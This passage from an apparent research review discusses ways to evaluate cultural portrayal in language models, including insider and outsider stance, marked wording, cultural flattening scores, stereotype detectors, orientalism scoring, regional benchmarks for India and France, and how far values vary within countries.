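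All three models mostly wrote as outsiders. Ministral wrote as an insider more often than the other two in 19 of the 21 combinations of country and topic. It also generalised most often in 19 of the 21, though only a small minority of each model's answers did so.

To see whether two properties go together, the researchers calculated the difference Δ = P(E | C) − P(E | not C), where C is one property and E is the other. In an invented example, if 30% of insider answers and 10% of outsider answers expressed empathy, Δ would be 20 points. Insider answers were more likely to express empathy, validation and emotion in many of the combinations, and answers with those cues were more likely to count as insider. Whether an answer followed Grice's maxims had little to do with whether it took an insider or outsider stance.

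Generalising language was also largely unrelated to stance. The results give little support to Pawar and colleagues' suggestion that a model without an insider's view might fall back on broad claims about the group. A model speaking as an insider can also generalise, since "we Indians never waste food" is as sweeping as "Indians never waste food". However, the judge's "generalising" labels were fairly often wrong, and random labelling errors tend to hide real relationships, so they could have hidden a weak one here.

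The method may have created part of the link between insider stance and human-like cues. A sentence such as "I understand how frustrating that is" could affect both the stance judge, because it uses a first-person pronoun, and the empathy judge, because it expresses empathy. Both judges were also the same Llama model with different instructions. The paper's discussion says that the link is not an artefact of the prompts, but its limitations section is more cautious and more convincing. The limitations section recommends repeating the test with a judge from another model family, and varying the emotional content while keeping the first-person wording fixed.

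Some of the stance labels may be wrong. Both human checkers accepted nearly all the "outsider" labels, but one rejected a quarter of the "insider" labels. They checked only Llama's answers, so the judge's accuracy on Ministral, which most often wrote as an insider, is unknown. The published instructions give the judge only the answer, without naming a country, and their worked examples are about teachers and nurses. The judge could therefore label an answer containing "we gamers" as "insider" even if nothing in it is about India.

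### Whether distance is a fault

When a model answers a direct question with "we take off our shoes at home", it makes a false claim, because it has no home and doesn't belong to any cultural group. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Bias to Positionality* that models "have only read" about the lives they describe, yet people tend to believe them more than they should. In a story or an interview script, the speaker is a character, so nobody is misled by "we".

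Avoiding "we" does not make a model neutral. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that a model always speaks from a position, built up in layers from the training text, the people who rated its answers, the company's instructions, the application and the conversation itself. They would ask "where is this spoken from?" instead of "is this biased?", because calling something biased assumes a neutral standard that nobody has supplied. Their argument is conceptual and has not been tested by an experiment, but it fits the interview scripts well, since a reporter who explains Obon but not Thanksgiving shows which country she is writing for.

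On one view, such scripts are flawed because they treat cultures unequally. Someone who explains a culture to outsiders has to see it partly as an outsider, or she will leave out things her readers don't know. A reader in Nairobi needs Thanksgiving explained as much as Obon, and a script that explains only Obon treats American culture as the norm. Equal treatment is also a useful standard because researchers can measure it. But a model could treat all cultures equally and still portray them badly, for example by making every people sound as strange as Miner made the Nacirema sound.

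On the other view, distance itself does harm, even if a model keeps the same distance from every culture. Said and Fabian objected to writing that turned people into objects of study, and extending the practice to Americans would not have satisfied them. If a reporter asks a Pakistani dancer only about tradition, readers never learn what she thinks about anything else, and limiting Henry to the same questions doesn't help her. But distance can also help, because outsiders ask about things that members have stopped noticing, and useful explanations often start with those things.

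The second view is right about the harm but wrongly blames the reporter's stance. The account loses its emic part, meaning the dancer's own reasons and opinions, which a reporter from anywhere can ask for. An evaluator can check for these directly instead of judging by the reporter's stance. The first view then applies to what an answer leaves unexplained, as long as the evaluator considers who is asking. Someone from Ohio needs more explanation of a wedding in Chennai than of Thanksgiving, so it is helpful for a model to provide it.

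When the model answers a question directly, the evaluator can count the times it claims to belong to a culture, and there should be none. For interview scripts, the evaluator can state in the prompt where the reporter comes from, which makes it clearer what she should already know. A reporter for a newspaper in Lusaka shouldn't need a Zambian to tell her that maize is a staple food, but she might ask what Thanksgiving is for while on assignment in Ohio. If the model writes her as unfamiliar with Zambian customs but familiar with American ones, it has kept an American point of view despite the prompt.

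## Checking for sweeping statements, exotic wording and empty disclaimers

Explaining Obon but not Thanksgiving is an example of what linguists call markedness, or unequal labelling. The extra word in "male nurse", for example, presents the man as the exception. One word can mark a culture in the same way, and a program can count such words. Sweeping statements are harder to find because they take at least a sentence. Empty disclaimers are harder still because they look like good practice until the reader compares them with the rest of the answer.

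### "Traditional" and explanations in brackets

*CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had three models describe an imaginary neighbour by completing prompts such as "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". The prompts covered 110 countries and regions and eight topics, including food, clothing, music and the picture on the front door. The researchers collected 100 completions for each combination of place and topic, or 88,000 per model.

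They then counted two kinds of marker. The first, a vocabulary marker, is the word "traditional" or the name of the culture, as in "traditional Algerian cuisine". The second is an explanation in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)". The phrase "Couscous and Merguez sausages" contains neither.

GPT-4 used far more markers than Llama 2 13B or Mistral 7B. Nearly all its completions about clothing for Central Asian, South Asian and what the study calls African-Islamic countries had a vocabulary marker. When vocabulary markers and brackets are counted together, Mistral marked Central Asia, the Middle East and East Asia most often, and English-speaking, Latin American and Nordic countries least often. Counted separately, brackets were most common for Central Asia, Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia.

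When the prompt gave no nationality, the markers almost disappeared. Only 12 of GPT-4's 800 completions had a vocabulary marker, ten of them about food, and none had brackets. The things GPT-4 and Mistral named in these completions overlapped most with those they named for Western European, English-speaking and Nordic neighbours.

This comparison between prompts with and without a nationality exaggerates the difference, because the culture's name itself counts as marked wording, so "Algerian cuisine" is counted even without "traditional". A prompt without a nationality gives the model no name to repeat. Comparing "My neighbor is Algerian" with "My neighbor is American" is fairer, and the regional differences show that the models treat those two unequally as well. An evaluator who repeats the test should count "traditional" separately from the culture's name.

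She should consider what each marker does for the reader. The brackets after "harira" help someone in Ohio, and the prompt may come from such a reader, since people rarely mention that a neighbour is Algerian if everyone on the street is. "Traditional" can be useful when it distinguishes an older form from a newer one, as in "She wore a traditional nine-yard sari for the ceremony and a modern one for the reception." The claim "Indians wear traditional clothing" gives almost no information and implies that Indians live in an earlier age than the reader does.

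The three models are old by now, but *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) still cites the finding and reports cultural bias with Chinese prompts too.

### A few words for every topic

Li and colleagues chose their markers in advance, so they could not have noticed a model that put snow into everything it wrote about Finland. Urman and colleagues used a method that can detect such a pattern. They wrote 280 requests for everyday scenes, such as "a living room", to study how image systems rewrite users' requests. They submitted each request to three commercial systems, first in English with no country and then for 31 pairings of a language and a place. For example, they paired Switzerland with German, French and Italian.

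Their Contextual Markedness Score compares the embeddings of two rewrites of the same scene:

CMS = 1 − cos(rewrite with no country, rewrite with a country)

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, so a score of 0 means naming the country changed nothing. Averaged over the scenes, the United States scored lowest in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, and the United Kingdom came next, at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland in Finnish scored highest, at up to 0.47, followed closely by the Middle East and North Africa.

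A high score is not a fault in itself, because a living room in Cairo should differ from one that could be anywhere. Urman and colleagues use the score only to show that the systems treat places unequally. The score also mixes language with culture, since the request about Finland was in Finnish and the baseline was in English. Language can't explain the whole ranking, though, because Germany, requested in German, scored lower than Australia and India, both requested in English.

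A second measure, the Cultural Flattening Score, looks for a small vocabulary that recurs whatever the topic. It is the average of two shares:

- **Prevalence** is the share of the different words added for a country that are distinctive of that country.
- **Spread** is the share of scenes in which at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words appears.

Swiss and Finnish scenes scored highest. Only 15% to 22% of the words added for them were distinctive, but the top ten appeared in 77% to 96% of the scenes. "Snow", "alpine" and "chalet" turned up almost regardless of the subject. The United States, Germany and Romania scored lowest.

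Urman and colleagues say that a culture is flattened only if prevalence and spread are both high, but a simple average lets one make up for the other. A country with a prevalence of 0.18 and a spread of 0.90 averages 0.54. A country where both are 0.45 averages only 0.45, although it comes closer to meeting both conditions. The geometric mean, √(prevalence × spread), reverses the order, with 0.40 for the first country and 0.45 for the second. Spread is probably the more useful number for judging text, and it is easy to calculate for the 400 answers about India in the test plan. If "spices" is one of the ten most distinctive words and appears in answers about commuting, the model is portraying India narrowly.

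Neither score shows whether the recurring words are clichés, so the researchers read the 20 most distinctive words for each place. For Egypt these included "pyramid", "sphinx" and "pharaonic", and for Mexico "sombrero" and "mariachi". DALL-E 3 turned "an opposition politician in Australia" into a scene with the Sydney Opera House and a koala. The researchers count these vocabularies as stereotypes because they are narrow and familiar.

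Some Arabic-speaking places had high markedness but only moderate flattening, because the added words changed more with the topic. Switzerland had moderate markedness and the most flattening, so a rich European country can also be portrayed narrowly.

AI-generated images show similar patterns. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) found that image generators depicted people from 13 "Global South" countries in much the same clothes whether they were cooking, hiking or at work, while the clothes of Americans, Britons and Australians changed with the activity. *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (Zhao and Liu, 2025) analysed 396 images and found that only the United States and the United Kingdom were shown mainly through political symbols such as flags. Even France and Germany were shown mostly through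 cultural symbols.

### Finding sentences that generalise

Searching for a group's name near a trait that people often attribute to it is a poor way to find sweeping statements. For *GeniL*, Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) took pairs such as "Nepalese" and "helpful" from a list of associations and collected about 50,000 web sentences in nine languages that contained both halves of a pair. Three people then labelled each sentence. On average across the languages, 5.9% of sentences generalised about a group, ranging from 1.9% in Hindi to 8.7% in Bengali. In one sentence that did not, "Nigerian" described a pop singer and "untrustworthy" described her fiancé. Counting pairs would therefore exaggerate the number of generalisations more than tenfold, and by more for some groups than for others, which could create a false difference between countries.

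The labels also distinguish promoting a generalisation ("As French they must be rude") from mentioning one ("people think the French are very rude"). The sentence "my French friends think I am rude" does neither. In English, 79% of the generalising sentences promoted the generalisation, compared with 45% in Arabic.

A good explanation for an outsider often has to mention a stereotype. "Many foreigners assume that Indians are vegetarian, but most Indian adults do not describe themselves that way" is useful because it names the belief it corrects. A detector that flags a stereotype even when a sentence mentions it without promoting it would penalise this example and pass an answer that avoided the subject.

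In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested for this kind of error in expert-written replies to hateful statements. The replies often repeated a few words of the statement to reject it. GPT-4 wrongly labelled 20% of the replies as using the hateful language themselves. Prompts that taught the distinction between use and mention reduced the errors. Newer models may do better, and an evaluator can easily check by including some corrected stereotypes in the sample she reviews by hand.

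Davani and colleagues also trained detectors on their labelled sentences and gave each a single score out of 100, which reflects both how many of the generalising sentences it finds and how many of the sentences it flags do generalise. A detector built on Google's PaLM 2 scored 76 in French and 67 in English but only 18 in Bengali, where random guessing would score about 9. The human labellers also agreed with each other less in Bengali, so the task may be harder in that language or the labels may be worse.

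These detectors check one sentence at a time, so they miss generalisations that run across two. In "I met a French man at the train station. Of course, he was rude!", neither sentence is sweeping, but "of course" implies that the French are rude. The detectors also miss generalisations in sentences that leave out either the group or the trait. Both problems can easily occur in explanations of a culture, since an answer may name Egyptians once and then call them "they" for several paragraphs.

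Another approach is to ask a model judge about specific features of a sentence. Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025), in *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, drew up a list from research on how people talk about groups. It includes these questions:

- Does the sentence refer to a whole group, part of it or one person?
- Does it label people with a noun ("Asians") or in another way ("he is Asian")?
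- Does it describe a lasting trait or something people did in a particular situation?
- Does it give a reason for the behaviour?

A test of the list used 100 sentences that express stereotypes about race or gender. Of the features on the list, reference to a whole group was most closely related to people's rankings of how strong the stereotypes were. GPT-4 agreed with the human annotators 83% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B agreed 81% of the time. Smaller models did worse, especially on questions about the behaviour.

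The models recognised claims about whole groups and about individuals well, but they had trouble with claims about part of a group. This is a serious weakness for judging explanations of a culture, because the best sentences often describe part of a group, as in "Many Tamil Brahmins eat no meat". The models also confused the tone of a group's label with the tone of the whole sentence, and abstract wording with concrete. Since all 100 test sentences were stereotypes, the study does not show how often the method would wrongly flag fair sentences.

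A judge's errors matter less if the evaluator knows how often they occur. Suppose a judge flags 60 of the 400 answers about India. The evaluator checks a sample and finds that 71% of the flags are right, the rate in the study by Pawar and colleagues, and that the judge missed a generalisation in 2% of the answers it passed. Her corrected estimate is 60 × 0.71 + 340 × 0.02, or about 49 answers. She needs to check answers about the United States separately, because the judge may make different errors there. Long answers also contain more sentences that could trigger a flag, so she should report a rate per sentence as well as per answer.

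### Scoring a whole explanation

An answer can avoid exotic wording and sweeping statements and still be lopsided as a whole. For example, each sentence may seem reasonable while the answer explains every event in Iraq by religion and every event in France by economics. Shahid (2026), in *Computational Orientalism*, tries to measure this with the Middle East Cultural Sensitivity Score. It has seven dimensions based on Said's criticisms, each scored from 0 (the pattern is absent) to 3 (the pattern organises the entire response), so a higher score is worse despite the name.

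Shahid wrote 140 opening prompts about subjects such as power, threat and change over time. Some were plain questions, some compared the Middle East with the West, some brought in gender, class or migration, and some invited the model to criticise its own assumptions. Three follow-up questions covered the institutions involved, who has the authority to interpret them, and what the model was taking for granted. This gave 140 four-turn conversations with each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Falcon3-7B, a small model from Abu Dhabi. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored all of them from a codebook and had to quote evidence for each score.

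| Dimension | Example of an indicator | GPT-4 | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | "The Arab world" as a single unit | 1.77 | 2.44 |
| Agency gap | Change happens to people, who do not bring it about | 1.52 | 2.48 |
| Epistemic centre | Western theories pass as plain analysis | 2.49 | 2.58 |
| Intelligibility asymmetry | "Tribal loyalties" there, "partisan polarization" in the West | 1.89 | 2.26 |
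| Temporal asymmetry | A society is "not yet ready for" something | 1.62 | 2.23 |
| Exoticisation | The region is enchanting or deficient | 1.04 | 1.63 |
| Legitimacy and authority | "Regime" or "strongman", with no account of support at home | 1.77 | 1.64 |
| Average | | 1.73 | 2.18 |

GPT-4 scored lowest for exoticisation, but the prompts were about politics and society, which gave it few occasions to exoticise. Questions about weddings and food might well produce more exotic wording. The dimension also combines romantic and disparaging descriptions, so a score of 1.04 does not show which kind the model used.

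Both models scored highest for treating Western frameworks as neutral. A hypothetical answer might call a tribal council's ruling "informal" because no state court issued it, without saying that this is only one way of defining law. Shahid considers this the most reliable result because the models scored almost the same despite their different sizes, so size can't explain it. But one judge scored both models, and their scores would also be similar if that judge gave nearly every political explanation a high score on this dimension. Scoring answers about Sweden or Canada on the same scale would help to settle this, but the study didn't include that comparison.

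The score also doesn't measure whether a description is true. In the conversation where GPT-4 scored worst relative to Falcon, it described political debate in the Middle East as "restricted" and "state-controlled" and treated Western debate as the standard. GPT-4 averaged 2.57, while Falcon, which described citizens pursuing their own aims within those limits, averaged 0.43. The state does control most of the press in some of these countries, and a fair answer should include that. GPT-4 went wrong by describing the whole region in terms of what it lacks, which obscures the difference between Saudi Arabia and Lebanon.

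The study has other considerable limits, which Shahid acknowledges. Shahid was the only researcher and used only one model judge. Shahid adjusted the codebook on 20 pilot conversations until the judge's scores roughly matched Shahid's own, but nobody measured agreement between independent raters. All the conversations were in English, and both models date from January 2025 or earlier. Falcon3-7B is much smaller than GPT-4, and small models tend to write with fewer qualifications, so its higher scores are not evidence that building a model in the Middle East makes it worse. The seven dimensions are useful as a list of things to look for, but the scores are much weaker evidence.

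### Empty disclaimers

The same judge marked each conversation for what Shahid calls "Said-washing", in which an answer acknowledges that the region is diverse but then generalizes about it anyway, typically by explaining what "Middle Eastern societies" are like. The judge found these empty disclaimers in 123 of GPT-4's 140 conversations (88%) and in 88 of Falcon's conversations. The share of individual answers containing one may be much lower, since each conversation had four turns. A lower count also doesn't imply a better portrayal, since Falcon's average score was worse than GPT-4's.

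Shahid suggests that training may reward the disclaimer and penalise open prejudice while leaving the rest of the explanation unchanged. The study did not test this, but GPT-4 responded to criticism in a similar way. In 125 conversations, the last question challenged its framework. GPT-4 rethought the framework in only 24 of them, and usually kept it and added qualifications.

GPT-4 could do better when the question called for it. Asked whose experience tends to disappear when people generalise about a region, it named Kurds, Yazidis, Bahá'ís and Berbers, and the judge scored the answer 0 on every dimension. So the model had the relevant knowledge, even if it rarely used it unprompted.

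Suppose someone who has to schedule calls with several offices asks when people in the Middle East have their weekend. This invented answer contains an empty disclaimer:

> "The Middle East is a hugely diverse region, and no two countries are alike. Generally speaking, though, religion shapes daily life in Middle Eastern societies, so the week revolves around Friday prayers."

An editor could delete the first sentence without changing anything else. The reader knows that countries differ but not which ones or how, so she will probably avoid Fridays everywhere. Replacing "Middle Eastern societies" with "many Middle Eastern societies" would make the answer more accurate but would not help her with the calls.

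In the rewritten version, the differences between countries are the answer:

> In Egypt and Saudi Arabia the weekend is Friday and Saturday, which leaves people free for the main weekly prayer. In Turkey and Lebanon it is Saturday and Sunday. The federal government of the United Arab Emirates switched from a Friday-Saturday weekend to a Saturday-Sunday one in 2022, partly to share more working days with its trading partners. Its offices close at midday on Fridays.

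The explanation still includes religion, but it also includes trade and a decision by a government in the region, with its date. The first two facts alone would be shorter and more useful than the original answer.

Sometimes a model has information that a custom varies, but not how. It can then specify where its information comes from, for example "This describes weddings in Cairo, and I don't know how far it holds in the countryside." Deleting that sentence would change the answer, because the reader would then apply a description of Cairo to all of Egypt.

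## Checking whether disagreement within a culture survives

The answer about Middle Eastern weekends became useful once it specified which countries differ and how. People within a country differ too, and an answer about "Indians" can easily hide this. An evaluator needs some idea of how much people disagree before she can judge how much of that disagreement an answer leaves out.

### Differences between countries and within them

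Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average. If researchers score people in several countries on how individualist they are, the total variance divides exactly into variance between countries, which comes from differences between their averages, and variance within countries, which comes from people who differ from their own country's average.

Take two equally large countries, and suppose that 20% of the variance lies between them:

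1. Set the variance within each country to 1. The variance between them must then be 0.25, because 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) is 20%.
2. Each country's average is √0.25 = 0.5 away from the overall average, on opposite sides, so the two averages are 1 apart. That is one standard deviation within a country, which most psychologists would call a large difference.
3. Pick one person at random from each country. The gap between their scores averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. If the scores follow a bell curve, the person from the lower-scoring country has the higher score 24% of the time.

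Someone who used the averages to guess which of the two people was more individualist would therefore be wrong about a quarter of the time. With many countries, the same 20% puts the averages of a typical pair of countries only about 0.7 standard deviations apart, and the guess would be wrong about 31% of the time.

Real figures are close to those in this example. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies of the values in Hofstede's model, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Depending on the value, 79% to 84% of the variance lay within countries rather than between them.

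Each of their data points was the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers. Averaging removes the differences among the people in a sample, so data on individuals should show even more of the variance within countries. Taras and colleagues cite a reanalysis of Hofstede's survey in which country explained only 1% to 7% of the variance in people's answers. But a single survey answer is partly noise, which counts as variance within countries. The researchers also had to merge some countries, such as all the Arab ones, and this too increases the within-country share. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but it is more than half in all these estimates.

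Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, reached a similar conclusion from three sets of surveys, including the World Values Survey, with answers from 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and rejected strong claims that culture determines people's values.

These results are about values. Customs can vary much more between countries than within them. Nearly everyone in India drives on the left and nearly everyone in the United States drives on the right, so almost all the variance lies between the two countries. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away, but they add that this would not extend to language, food or traditions. A traveller can therefore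 rely on a country label more to predict what her hosts will serve than to predict what they believe.

### Why country is still a useful label

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, August 2026) reports a finding that seems to point the other way. The study used the World Values Survey to compare groups that differed in only one respect, such as young women in two countries, or young women and young men in the same country. It measured the difference between two groups' answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when both groups spread their answers over the options in the same way and 1 when they have no answer in common.

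The average divergence was 0.478 between groups from different countries, compared with 0.288 between groups that differed in education, 0.281 for income, 0.272 for age and 0.214 for gender. In about 82% of comparisons, groups from different countries diverged more than groups that differed in education.

Both findings can be true because they compare country with different things. Taras and colleagues compare it with everything else that makes people differ, including temperament, upbringing and chance. Jian and colleagues compare it with four other labels, one at a time. If country accounted for 15% of the variance in some value, education 3%, age and income 2% each, and gender 1%, country would be by far the best single label, but 77% of the variance would remain among people who share all five labels.

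Some of the divergence is probably due to chance, because the groups can be tiny. In one published example, a group of young Ethiopians split 62.5% to 37.5%, as they would if five of eight people had chosen one option. But chance raises all five figures, so it is unlikely to explain why country comes first.

The two studies disagree about whether another label could explain more of the variation in values than country does. In the data Taras and colleagues pooled, occupation accounted for about half of the variance among sample averages in acceptance of hierarchy, more than country did. Its share of the variance among individuals would probably be much smaller. Jian and colleagues did not test occupation. For the value Hofstede called masculinity, which favours competition over caring for others, country accounted for 18.5% of the variance and occupation for 12.8%. Taras and colleagues still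 prefer occupation there because it has only seven categories, compared with 32 countries and regions.

Someone judging a description can reasonably start with the country, and a claim that begins "Indians tend to" can be accurate. The description is misleading if it would lead a reader to expect the next Indian she meets to match the average.

### Regional differences in India

Customs can also differ between parts of a country. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, recruited five people in each of five Indian regions and asked all of them 611 open questions about everyday life. A region counted as having an answer if at least four of its five people agreed. The 515 questions that had an answer in at least one region became a benchmark called INDICA.

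Only 132 questions had an answer from all five regions, and all five gave the same answer to 52 of them (39%). When asked when shops most often offer discounts, people in the North, West and Central regions named Diwali, people in the East named Durga Puja, and people in the South named Diwali and Pongal, a harvest festival. People in all five regions agreed that tinted car windows are not allowed. The regions agreed on 22.6% of all the questions about traffic and transport, but only 1.8% of all those about festivals and rituals.

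Any two regions of India agreed on 60% to 68% of the questions to which both had an answer, so Madhusudan and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that everyday cultural knowledge there is "predominantly regional, not national". The rule for agreement was also strict. "Silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers about fabric for celebrations. So did jewellery, the North's answer about gifts for new parents, and bangles, the South's answer, even though bangles are jewellery.

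Having only five people per region also makes national agreement hard to find. The table shows what would happen if the same share of people in every region gave the same answer:

| Share of people who give the answer | Chance that a region agrees on it | Chance that all five regions do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 74% | 22% |
| 90% | 92% | 65% |

A custom that 80% of people followed in every part of India would therefore usually fail to count as national. The small sample matters less when two regions each have an answer and the answers differ. If only 20% of people in a region follow a custom, the chance that at least four of five respondents name it is 0.7%. So most of these differences are probably real, except those the strict matching created.

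This calculation assumes that the five people were a random sample of their region, but they came from an online recruitment platform, which probably favours English speakers who use the internet a lot. The same five people supplied all of a region's answers, so if they were all from one large city, hundreds of answers would describe that city. "South India" includes Kerala and Tamil Nadu, which have different languages and food, so even a perfect sample of the region would hide some differences. The researchers acknowledge this, and that they did not look at religion or caste.

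### What models know about regions

Madhusudan and colleagues then put the questions to eight models, naming a region each time, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" The models answered in their own words, and Gemini 3 Flash compared their answers with the respondents'. For each model, 13% to 21% of answers were fully correct and another 61% to 75% were partly correct. If partly correct answers count as half, every model scores about 50%.

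The scores are low mostly because the answers contained too much. The researchers examined 100 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's partly correct answers and found that 89 had only added material, while one had only left something out. For example, people in Western India said to avoid black on auspicious holidays, and the models added the day of the new moon, mourning and particular days of the week. Some of those additions may be true of Western India, and an outsider might want to know them. The benchmark counts them against the model because they were not in the short answer that four people agreed on.

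Outright errors made up only 11% to 18% of the answers. That is still a lot for an outsider who cannot tell which answers are wrong, but it is far less than four out of five. The extra material can also be a fault if a model gives the same general information about India whichever region the question names. To test for this, researchers could ask about several regions and check how much of the added material was the same.

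Results look very different on the French benchmark *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which has 3,132 multiple-choice questions about the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered about 95% correctly, and two versions of GLM-5.3 answered 85% to 87%. The best of 32 smaller open models managed about 76%.

Picking the right option from a list is easier than matching somebody else's short reply, so the results don't show that models know the regions of France five times as well as those of India. Many of the French questions are also about the economy, transport or local government, subjects with published facts. An earlier Gemini model wrote the questions, which Almeida Carneiro and colleagues say may have helped its successor. The French results do show that strict scoring of free answers can't be the only evidence on whether models lack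 regional knowledge. Neither benchmark shows whether a model would mention a regional difference to someone who asked about the whole country.

Madhusudan and colleagues came closer to this with 79 questions on which at least three regions had different answers. They removed the region's name and offered each region's answer as an option. If the models had no preference, each region would get about 20% of the choices. Central India got 25% to 29% and North India 22% to 26%, while the West got 13% to 18% and the East 13% to 19%.

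All eight models leaned the same way, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each model answered every question 30 times, and repeated answers to one question add little information. If a model gave the same answer every time it was asked a question, the margin of error with 79 questions would be about 9 points, roughly the largest excess for Central India. Equal shares are also a doubtful standard, because a model that has to give one answer for all of India might reasonably choose the most widespread custom, and the regions differ in size. Uttar Pradesh alone has about a sixth of the country's people.

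The multiple-choice format also forces the model to present one region's custom as India's. In a written answer, the model could say that the custom varies by region, so an evaluator should check whether it says so.

### Variety among answers and variety within one

Suppose 60% of the families in a town serve a vegetarian meal at weddings and 40% serve meat. A model that always answers "vegetarian" matches a randomly chosen family 60% of the time. A model that answers "vegetarian" in 60% of conversations and "meat" in the other 40% matches only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Scoring each answer against one person's reply therefore gives a higher score to the model that leaves out the disagreement.

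The more varied model does not help an outsider much either. She usually asks only once, so she hears about one custom and has no reason to suspect there is another. She needs a single answer that covers both, such as "Families here serve either, though vegetarian meals are somewhat more common."

Most research on this subject has measured how much answers vary, often to find out whether models could replace people in surveys. Wang and colleagues compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 American demographic identities. When the models answered as members of a group, their replies varied less than those of the group's real members. This was still true when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. The same could easily happen when a model is told to "answer as an Indian".

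In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison across countries. They surveyed 15,000 people, using representative samples from Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Participants read everyday requests to a chatbot and chose the reply they liked best. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and some people would want religious comfort in reply while others would want secular advice.

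The researchers wrote replies for two contrasts in values that earlier work had derived from the World Values Survey: religion and tradition versus reason and social change, and economic and physical security versus personal autonomy. Within every country, people's choices varied widely on both. Almost all the English replies from 21 models favored secular reasoning and personal autonomy.

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' replies align with only 41% of human preferences. To get this figure, they took the lowest model score on each of two contrasts and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% of people leaned further towards tradition or security than any model on at least one contrast. The figure does not mean that people disliked 59% of the replies.

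The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much more people varied than the models. Each person saw 20 of the 60 requests, so a score on one contrast rested on about seven choices. If people had chosen at random, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores were averages across three times as many requests, so chance affected them less. But chance can't explain why people's scores centred on the middle of both scales while the models' scores were all towards one corner.

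The models could produce the missing views, but they rarely did so unless the request called for variety. When Zhang and colleagues collected four separate replies to a request, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time, averaged over the models. This rose to 60% when they asked a model to write four replies at once "that represent diverse values". For replies that emphasised security, it rose from 30% to 53%. The researchers used this request for diverse replies to collect Community Alignment, a public set of more than 233,000 comparisons between replies.

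These preferences were about how a chatbot should talk to its user, and a model could describe them fairly even if its own answers reflected none of them. Repeated answers, even from many models, can all miss the same common view, so an evaluator can't treat the range of views in a model's answers as the range in the country.

### How language and framing narrow the picture

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and compared their answers with those of people in each country. The researchers sometimes asked a model to imagine being, for example, a Moroccan, and sometimes asked how an average Moroccan would respond. They wrote the prompts in both English and the local language (Arabic, Persian or Turkish).

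Accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the model's answer and the country's average, divided by the length of the scale. If people average 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, it scores 1 − 0.4/3, or about 0.87. Switching from English to the local language lowered the score by 0.05 on average, or 0.15 of a point on that scale. Nearly every model did worse in the local language, including models built for Arabic.

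Prompting in Arabic also made the countries look more alike. With English prompts, the models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 46.5% of the questions. With Arabic prompts, they did so on 66.5%, and even Iraq and Sudan received nearly identical answers. People in those countries answered the surveys less uniformly. Some identical answers are likely when a question has only four or so options, and Zahraei and colleagues do not report how often the most common human answer was the same in all 14 countries. But the small number of options can't explain the 20-point rise, because the questions and countries were the same in both languages.

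*The Masked Advantage*, by contrast, found that local languages give models better access to facts about local culture. Zahraei and colleagues asked about opinions and could not separate weaker cultural understanding from a weaker command of the language. Arabic is also spoken in many countries, so it is harder to infer where a person lives from their writing in Arabic than from their writing in Turkish. An evaluator who tests an Arabic version of her questions should include at least two Arab countries to see whether the answers still differ.

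On sensitive subjects such as gender equality and religious tolerance, asking the models about an average person brought them closer to a country's average opinion than asking them to imagine being that person. But it also narrowed the range of opinions, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' answers and people's answers rose slightly, from 0.435 to 0.451.

A model can match a country's average answer and still miss the disagreement within it. Suppose half of a country's people answer 1 on a four-point scale and the other half answer 4, for an average of 2.5. A model that predicts half 2s and half 3s has the same average, so its accuracy score is perfect. But nobody in the country gave either answer, and the divergence between the predicted and actual answers is 1, the highest possible. An outsider would read that people there hold moderate views, when they are split between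 the two extremes.

Most outsiders ask about a culture as a whole, with questions like "What do Moroccans think about divorce?" A model can answer with an accurate average and still hide the disagreement among Moroccans. The test used survey answers, which can change with the layout of the options, so it would be worth repeating with written descriptions.

### When the asker names a kind of person

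An outsider could try to bring out differences within a culture by asking about particular people, such as young women or elderly men, but a study of an unusual model suggests that this may produce the wrong differences. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) tested JEV, which gives a probability for each option in a list and never writes text. They had it answer a 24-question values survey as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas. One persona for each country had only a nationality, and the others also had a gender, an age group or both.

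The researchers compared JEV's answers with the published difference between the two countries on Hofstede's dimensions. In English, the answers covered 96% of the difference when the personas had only a nationality, and 85% when gender and age were added. In Arabic, the figure fell from 81% to 57%. The drop has no obvious real-life explanation, because the Saudi and American personas always had the same age and gender. The model may simply give each label less weight when there are more of them. The size of the drop is uncertain because the figures for nationality alone come from a single pair of personas in each language.

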